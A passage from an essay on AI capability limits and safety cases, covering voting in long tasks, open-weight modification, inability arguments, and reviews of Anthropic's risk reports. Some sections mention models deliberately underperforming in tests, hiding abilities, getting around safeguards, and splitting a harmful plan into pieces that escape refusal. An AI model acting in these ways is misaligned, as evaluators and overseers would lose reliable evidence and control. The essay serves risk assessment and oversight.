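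For each move, the scaffold collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose the right answer has probability p and all wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. The right answer then gets k votes ahead first with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k). The table applies this formula to a model that gets one move in a thousand wrong, roughly the error rate in the experiment.

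| Required lead | Chance of a wrong decision on one move | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in 1 million | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |

The system solved the puzzle without error. It made more than three million calls, because every move needed at least three, but used a small and fairly cheap model, gpt-4.1-mini. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that the other proprietary models they considered would have cost thousands of dollars more.

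By the same formula, a task a thousand times longer would require a lead of four votes instead of three for a 95% chance of a perfect run. A model that got one move in ten wrong would need a lead of eight on the original task for the same chance, and about ten calls per move.

These savings depend on dividing the task into small steps. If one call makes many moves, two calls support the same answer only when their whole sequences match. For a model with 99% accuracy per move, making 100 moves per call would roughly double the total cost, and making 1,000 would multiply it by more than 10,000.

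The experiment proves less about intelligence than its length suggests, because an ordinary computer program can solve the puzzle and the prompt contained the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues accept both points, since they wanted to test whether a model can carry out a plan, not whether it can invent one. Still, the result shows that a small error rate per step does not always prevent a model from completing a long task. The researchers removed that limit by changing how they used the model, without improving the model itself.

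Meyerson and colleagues think this design could make AI safer, because each call has a narrow job that people can check, and small models may be enough. That is plausible when the operator wants the work checked. But dividing the work could also help a criminal, since a model that would refuse a whole harmful plan may not recognise a small piece of it.

### Where voting fails

Voting among copies of a model removes only the mistakes they do not share. If each copy is right 90% of the time, but half of its mistakes come from a fault that affects every copy, at least 5% of the answers will still be wrong after voting.

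| Number of voters | Right answers if mistakes are independent | Right answers if half of the mistakes are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 94.9% |
| Unlimited | approaches 100% | approaches 95% |

In the Hanoi experiment, mistakes seemed independent at first. The team ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves and found none that it got wrong both times. But in the full run, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason. One took 18 votes to settle. In the wrong answers that the paper prints, the model misjudged which disk was on top of a peg and chose the same illegal move each time. If that mistake had been more common than the right answer, extra votes would have made the wrong move more likely to win.

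The team reduced shared errors by discarding any answer that was very long or wrongly formatted, a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (words or parts of words) were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Rewording the prompt for each voter or using different models might also help. But Meyerson and colleagues describe shared errors as an open problem in machine learning, and one wrong step can make a long task fail.

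Many tasks are also difficult to divide. A single line of text can describe every disk in the Hanoi puzzle, so the next call has all the information it needs. In a research project or an attack on an unfamiliar computer network, much of the relevant information is hidden, and people may not know the steps in advance. Meyerson and colleagues began to address this with a version that divides tasks by itself. It solved every five-digit multiplication in a small test and reached about 95% on six-digit ones. But multiplication has well-known steps, and it is still unclear how many important tasks do.

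Voting also requires answers that someone can compare. Two programs may do the same thing with different code, and two good research plans may have nothing in common. A second model can judge whether answers agree, but its mistakes then affect the result. Voting also can't produce a good answer when none of the options is good. A vote among the evaluations that models designed for METR, for example, would have chosen a useless one.

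Someone who can check answers directly doesn't need a vote. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time. With three independent attempts, there is a 66% chance that at least one is right, and a perfect verifier would find it. A majority vote would be right only 22% of the time if the wrong attempts all agreed. Redundancy therefore works best when the right answer is common or easy to recognise. It helps very little when the answer is neither, and this kind of limit will probably last longest.

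### What customers pay for

Developers have strong commercial reasons to make AI reliable, because reliability can determine whether a product is worth buying. In a hypothetical example, an agent saves a company $100 each time it completes a task, and each failure costs $150 to find and repair. At a 50% success rate, the company loses an average of $25 a task. At 80% it gains $50, and at 95% it gains $87.50.

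Companies are advertising this kind of improvement. Microsoft's *Optimizing the frontier* reports that programmers accept code from one of the company's small models 10% more often than code from two competing models. Microsoft then trained the same model further to work in Excel, and claims that it performs about as well as GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks at a lower cost. These are a seller's claims about its own products, but they show what Microsoft thinks customers want and how further training can serve a particular market.

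The million-step experiment, reported in *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), also came mainly from a company, Cognizant. The paper presents the method as a way to bring AI into hospitals, factories and government offices, where one mistake can disrupt a whole process.

This is a problem for the argument from present limits, because anyone who relies on AI being unreliable is relying on a defect that the industry is spending money to fix. Customers who want an agent to finish a week of honest work need it to plan, notice mistakes and recover from them, and a long harmful task requires these skills too.

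The incentive is stronger for some limits than for others. Few customers will pay for an agent that can handle dangerous pathogens or hide from a security team, so progress on those abilities may depend more on spillover from other work. Customers also care most about common tasks, so a model can satisfy nearly all its users and still fail badly in rare conditions. Microsoft's claim about Excel covers only common tasks.

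Paying for reliability also does not guarantee that developers will achieve it. Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains, even though companies already had strong reasons to want more. This supports the sceptic, but it would support her more if people had tried redundancy and careful checking on most long tasks and found that they did not work.

### Models that anyone can modify

People other than the original developer can also remove a limit. When a company releases a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), others can download the model, train it further and put it in their own scaffold.

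Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. Further training at 1% of that cost would come to $500,000, and some methods cost no more than 0.01%, or $5,000. A great many organisations could afford such modifications, though few could afford the original training. Rules that apply only to very large training runs would not cover these modifications.

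A company that hosts its own model can watch how people use it and cut off anyone who misuses it, as Anthropic did with the espionage group. It can't do this once people run the model on their own computers, and it can't recall the copies. A method discovered a year after release can still improve every copy. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend treating any measurement of dangerous abilities as a lower bound, and taking precautions before a model's abilities reach a dangerous level.

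Open models usually trail the best closed ones, which gives defenders some time. The amount of time depends on the pace of progress as well as on the delay. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months, an open model eight months behind has a quarter of their horizon. But the gap may be smaller for someone who uses the open model well. In Meyerson and colleagues' projections, gpt-oss-20B, an open model, was the cheapest way to solve the 20-disk puzzle. They chose gpt-4.1-mini instead only because its service was more dependable.

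### Do limits keep falling?

Poor performance on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is a recent example of a limit that AI systems overcame quickly. The benchmark places them in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best leading model scored 0.5% at the benchmark's release in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard scaffold, which the foundation treats as the like-for-like comparison. The same model scored 99.9% on the same day with another scaffold, which used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's context.

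Anyone who relied in March on AI's inability to handle such environments would have been wrong within six months. The difference between the two September scores also shows how much the scaffold can affect performance.

But benchmark scores may rise faster than AI systems overcome their weaknesses in general, because people who design benchmarks look for tasks that present models fail, and some of those failures turn out to be easy to fix. Test environments also respond immediately, and developers can train systems on similar ones as often as they like. A real laboratory experiment may take weeks to give a single result, and extra computing power cannot make cells grow faster.

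Bengio replies to arguments from AI's present weakness that the trend matters more than the current level of ability. He admits that the GPT-4-era systems he was writing about reasoned and planned less well than people and often behaved inconsistently. He also accepts that closing the gap may take breakthroughs and that progress could stall for decades. But most AI researchers, including Bengio, had thought a system as capable as ChatGPT was decades away, so he distrusts anyone who is sure that the next advance is far away.

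A sceptic can answer that the trend may not continue. Rapid progress often slows, and people notice the trends that continued more than those that stopped. Bengio's humility is also a reason to doubt forecasts of continued progress, because researchers who were wrong about ChatGPT may be wrong about what comes next. A general rise in test scores does not show that AI will gain the particular ability a given catastrophe requires.

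This answer works against anyone who treats the trend as proof of danger by a certain date, but it does not show that any particular limit will last. The sceptic has a stronger case with a specific limit, such as dependence on slow physical experiments, than with unreliability in general, which developers already know several ways to reduce.

Bengio's argument also does not require confidence that the trend will continue, because his concern is that laws, regulators and treaties can take years or decades to put in place. Suppose a treaty takes five years to negotiate, and a sceptic is 80% sure that a limit whose loss would be dangerous will last at least that long. If governments start now, there is a 20% chance that the limit falls before the treaty is ready, but if they wait for it to fall, the treaty will come five years too late.

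## How can anyone show that a model is incapable of harm?

A company about to release a model has to judge what that particular model can do, however the limits of AI in general change. Testers can't observe an inability directly, so they can only watch the model fail at something and argue that it would also fail at causing a catastrophe.

A developer can make this argument formally in a safety case, which uses evidence to argue that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear power, aviation and several other industries use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces them to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, which made people doubt that following fixed design rules was enough. The developer writes the case before a major decision, such as a release, and someone else reviews it. The system is presumed unsafe unless the case is convincing.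 The paper also reports the criticism that safety cases can give false assurance. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, but there is little empirical evidence either way.

"Safe enough" needs a definition too. Buhl and colleagues give an example limit of a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, use the example of a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the whole period of use. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set no number because evaluators cannot yet measure AI risk reliably enough to compare it with one. They are probably right, since a few dozen test runs cannot distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in ten million.

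### The steps of an inability argument

An inability argument claims that a system could not cause the harm even if nobody tried to stop it. Clymer and colleagues set out its standard structure, which comes to six claims:

1. A red team, meaning a group that plays the part of the attacker, has listed the ways in which users or the AI system itself could cause a catastrophe if nobody restricted the system.
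2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe test tasks chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the plans on the list.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after developers fine-tune it (train it further) to succeed at them.
4. This fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will go on failing throughout the deployment window, the period that the safety case covers, even as it learns or people modify it.
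6. The red team is roughly as good at finding ways to cause harm as the users and AI systems it is standing in for.

This argument is demanding because developers have to assume the system has every advantage, including an unmonitored server and plenty of computing power. If it still could not cause a catastrophe, it does not matter much whether a filter breaks or a thief copies the model.

A model that fails a good proxy task is probably safe in that respect, but passing does not prove that a model is dangerous. Similarly, someone who cannot bake an edible loaf after a week of lessons cannot run a bakery, but learning to bake one does not prove that a person can run a bakery. When a model passes, the developer loses that evidence of safety.

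How a model is trained before a test matters as much as the test result. Clymer and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples, the gold standard for arguments that a model is incapable of harm. If a model still fails after training on examples of people doing the task, that is strong evidence that it cannot do the task, at least by the methods in the examples. Failure after reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for success, is weaker evidence, because the model may never have succeeded during practice and so never been rewarded.

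### One claim about computer attacks

The template by Goemans and colleagues applies this structure to cyberattacks. Its top claim is that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test that claim directly, so the template breaks it into smaller and smaller claims until testers can measure them.

The first split is between conventional attacks and novel ones. For conventional attacks, developers can use past experience to list risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the paper's example, the AI system helps a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The system counts as helping if it lets the non-expert perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice, who is one tier up. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to start with the easiest risk models, because a system that cannot help with the least sophisticated attacks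 is unlikely to help with harder ones.

Developers then replace the general claim about infrastructure with a claim about test tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, which are security puzzles on practice systems, and tests the model's ability to find weaknesses separately from its ability to exploit them. Developers must show that puzzle results reflect real skill, either by asking experts or by seeing how people of known skill perform. Testers can run the model alone or with a person overseeing it, or compare how well people do with and without its help.

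Anyone with the test results can check the lowest-level claim, such as "the model did not score higher than the apprentice baseline on the vulnerability discovery tasks". The claims above it depend on assumptions that cannot be checked from the test results, for example that the list of risk models is complete and that the puzzles resemble real work. Goemans and colleagues write these assumptions into the template, along with "defeaters", specific reasons the evidence might not support a claim.

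This method doesn't cover novel attacks, because developers can't design a test for an attack nobody has imagined. The template instead asks developers to watch for such attacks after release, revise the safety case if they find one and respond effectively. This is sensible, but a promise to react doesn't show that the model lacks an ability. Reacting also helps much less if the developer has published the model's weights, since no one can recall the copies.

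The bottom claim would probably not hold for the leading models of late 2026. Two of them broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, well beyond what one would expect of an apprentice. Developers could still use the template for weaker models or for other kinds of harm.

### How the steps fail

A red team can miss a route to harm because it can only test for plans it has thought of. A perfect test of Aum Shinrikyo's biological skills would have shown that the cult was incompetent at biology, but it killed people with sarin, a chemical weapon. Clymer and colleagues expect the sixth claim to be hard to justify, partly because users may combine a model with software that the red team never tried.

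Two red teams that work separately can give a rough estimate of how many plans both have missed. Suppose the first finds 20 plans, the second finds 18, and 12 of these are the same. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20 plans, or 60%. If its 18 plans are also 60% of all the plans that exist, there are 30 in total. The teams have found 26 different plans between them, so four are missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because a plan that one team finds hard to think of is likely to be hard for the other too.

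A test may be a poor proxy for real harm because it measures a skill the harmful plan does not need, or leaves out help that a real attacker would have. For example, a model working alone might fail a puzzle because it misreads an error message, a mistake that a criminal using it would have pointed out. Testing people together with the model reduces this problem but takes much more time.

**Weak elicitation.** Elicitation is testers' effort to get the best performance a model is capable of, and it can completely change a result. If testers had tried GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with only the weaker of its two scaffolds, they would have badly underestimated the model. A model might also deliberately underperform in tests, and its failures would then be poor evidence of inability.

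**Later modification.** People can cheaply improve a finished model, so a test on release day does not show what the model will be able to do a year later. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case with a buffer that allows for a year of expected improvements in scaffolds and prompts, and for additional training that uses over 10% of the original training's computing power. Once improvements exceed the buffer, the developer has to write a new case.

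For example, suppose experts consider a model dangerous if it passes half of a set of proxy tasks. The developer expects a year of better scaffolds to add 15 percentage points to the model's score, and further training to add 10. To stay under the threshold, the model must score below 25% today. If someone invents a scaffold that adds 30 points, the case no longer holds, even though the model has not changed. If the weights are public, the deployment window has no natural end.

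If every recent model passes a test, developers can no longer use it to show that a model lacks an ability or to tell a slightly stronger model from a much stronger one. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), this has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research.

Models can keep scoring zero on a very hard test until just before one succeeds every time. GPT-5.6 Sol's zero on AISI's hardest network was correct, but no one could have predicted from it that GPT-6 Astra would solve the network every time. Developers also need tests of intermediate difficulty, so that they can detect an ability while it is still developing.

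Even a perfect proxy task leaves some doubt, because a model that has failed every time might still succeed occasionally if it were run more times. The table shows the highest success rate compatible with a given number of failures in a row, at 95% confidence, and the chance that someone who makes 50 independent attempts at that rate succeeds at least once.

| Failures in a row | Highest compatible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts |
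|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 78% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |

Thirty failures in 30 attempts cannot rule out that a model succeeds nearly one time in ten. That rate would be enough for an attacker if failed attempts take little effort and nobody notices them. The true rate may well be zero, but testers need more than the count to establish that. They often have other reasons to think so, for example if the model never gets past the first step.

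### Reading a null result

Experiments with people raise the same difficulty. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work in biology, some with help from AI. The success rate was 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it. This does not prove that AI is no help to novices in biology, though it could easily be reported that way.

The percentages correspond to four successes among 77 people with AI and five among 76 without. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval for the difference from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to about 7 points better. The trial therefore does not rule out that AI doubles the success rate, since doubling the 6.6% rate without AI would take an improvement of only 6.6 points.

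It was also unlikely to detect one. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. To raise that chance to 80%, it would have needed more than 600 people.

Success at the separate tasks within the project is more informative, because people complete single tasks more often than the whole project. A later estimate was that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore that AI helped somewhat, but the data are also compatible with AI making success about a quarter less likely, or more than two and a half times as likely. The trial was too imprecise for its finding of "no significant difference" to show that AI made no difference.

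The total number of novices who succeeded does offer some reassurance. Only four of the 77 with AI did, so the true success rate with AI is unlikely to have been above about 13%. Most novices with those AI models could not do the work, whatever the models added. Each attempt at laboratory work also takes much longer than an attempted computer break-in, so it is harder to make up for failures by trying again.

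But that reassurance applies only to novices using models from mid-2025, not to trained biologists, who might need help with only one difficult step, or to the much stronger models of late 2026. The laboratory tasks were also proxies, so anyone who uses the result in a safety case still has to argue that people who fail at these tasks could not cause a catastrophe in some other way.

### Two reviews of one company's argument

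Anthropic's reports on automated research show how the argument that a model is incapable of harm changes as models improve. The first, in February 2026, concluded that the risk was very low, relying on a survey of how people used Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that this evidence did not adequately support the conclusion.

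METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed only because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in a key field.

Anthropic was therefore probably right about the risk, but its argument did not do what a safety case is supposed to do, which is inform the decision to release a model. Evidence from after the release comes too late for that decision. The lack of public reports is also weak evidence about research inside companies, which outsiders seldom see. METR recommended a larger survey with better framing and more precise answer options, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would give earlier warning.

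The conclusion also covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models. AISI had published tests of the stronger Claude Mythos Preview in April, before METR's review came out. If reviewers take three months to check an argument about one model, the developer may have built the next one before they finish.

Anthropic's second report, in August, covered February to July. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less confidence, because the best tests had become too easy for its models. A developer whose models no longer fail its tests needs other evidence, and much of the argument shifted to whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research, which is the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to its threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the February report, so the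 standard differs slightly between the two reports.

In the public version of its report, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

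In November, METR agreed that the risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set to give itself time to prepare. This agreement is less reassuring than the one in May, which depended on evidence that a model could not do something.

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is also far too small to measure, as the wide range around METR's estimate for October shows. With that much uncertainty, "not yet by a factor of 2" is a reasonable guess but not a demonstration. The developer has the burden of proof in a safety case, so a company whose estimate falls just below a threshold should act as though it had crossed the threshold.

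METR needed unusual access to get even this far. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it had test scores for unreleased models, staff surveys by team, records of code and spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews. This evidence is much better than the February survey, but Anthropic's redactions prevent outside readers from checking most of the reasoning.

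### When a model is no longer incapable

In 2024, Buhl and colleagues thought that developers could base safety cases for the systems of the time on a lack of dangerous abilities, but that this argument would no longer be central as systems improved. Developers of much more dangerous systems would have to show that their safeguards work, or that a system would not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. They added that nobody yet knew how to show this reliably. AISI, which employed four of the seven researchers behind the cyber template, has taken a similar view.

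Clymer and colleagues predicted that after inability, developers would turn to control, the argument that a system could do harm if left alone but cannot get around the measures that restrain it. Developers would then turn to trustworthiness, the argument that a system behaves well even though it could do harm. Finally, systems may become so complex that people have to rely on AI advisers to judge whether other AI systems are safe, which they call deference.

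The control argument is the closest to the inability argument, because developers still have to show that a catastrophe is impossible with the safeguards in place. A red team assumes that some users and some copies of the model are doing all they can to cause one, and tries to defeat the safeguards. Showing that a model is trustworthy requires a different kind of evidence, because testers may see it behave well in a million conversations and still miss a rare input that makes it misbehave disastrously. Users may also put more effort into finding such inputs than the testers did.

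Anthropic was already combining these arguments in August 2026. The misalignment section of its report contains eight main claims. The first is a limited inability claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Others are that severe misalignment is unlikely, a claim about trustworthiness, and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm, a claim about control. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but people can read that review and disagree with it, so this is still far from deference.

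Combining several arguments can strengthen a safety case, since harm might require all of them to fail. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, a 10% chance that it would misuse it and a 10% chance that the safeguards would fail. If these are independent, the chance of harm is one in a thousand. But they may not be independent. A model that is better at hiding its abilities than its developers believe might also be better at getting around their safeguards, so one mistaken belief about the model could undermine all three estimates.

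Once a model has a dangerous ability, small oversights also matter more. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, and reassessed the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as a result. Such a gap does no harm if the model cannot help anyone make these weapons, but if it can, people's safety depends on nobody finding the gap or on another safeguard still working.
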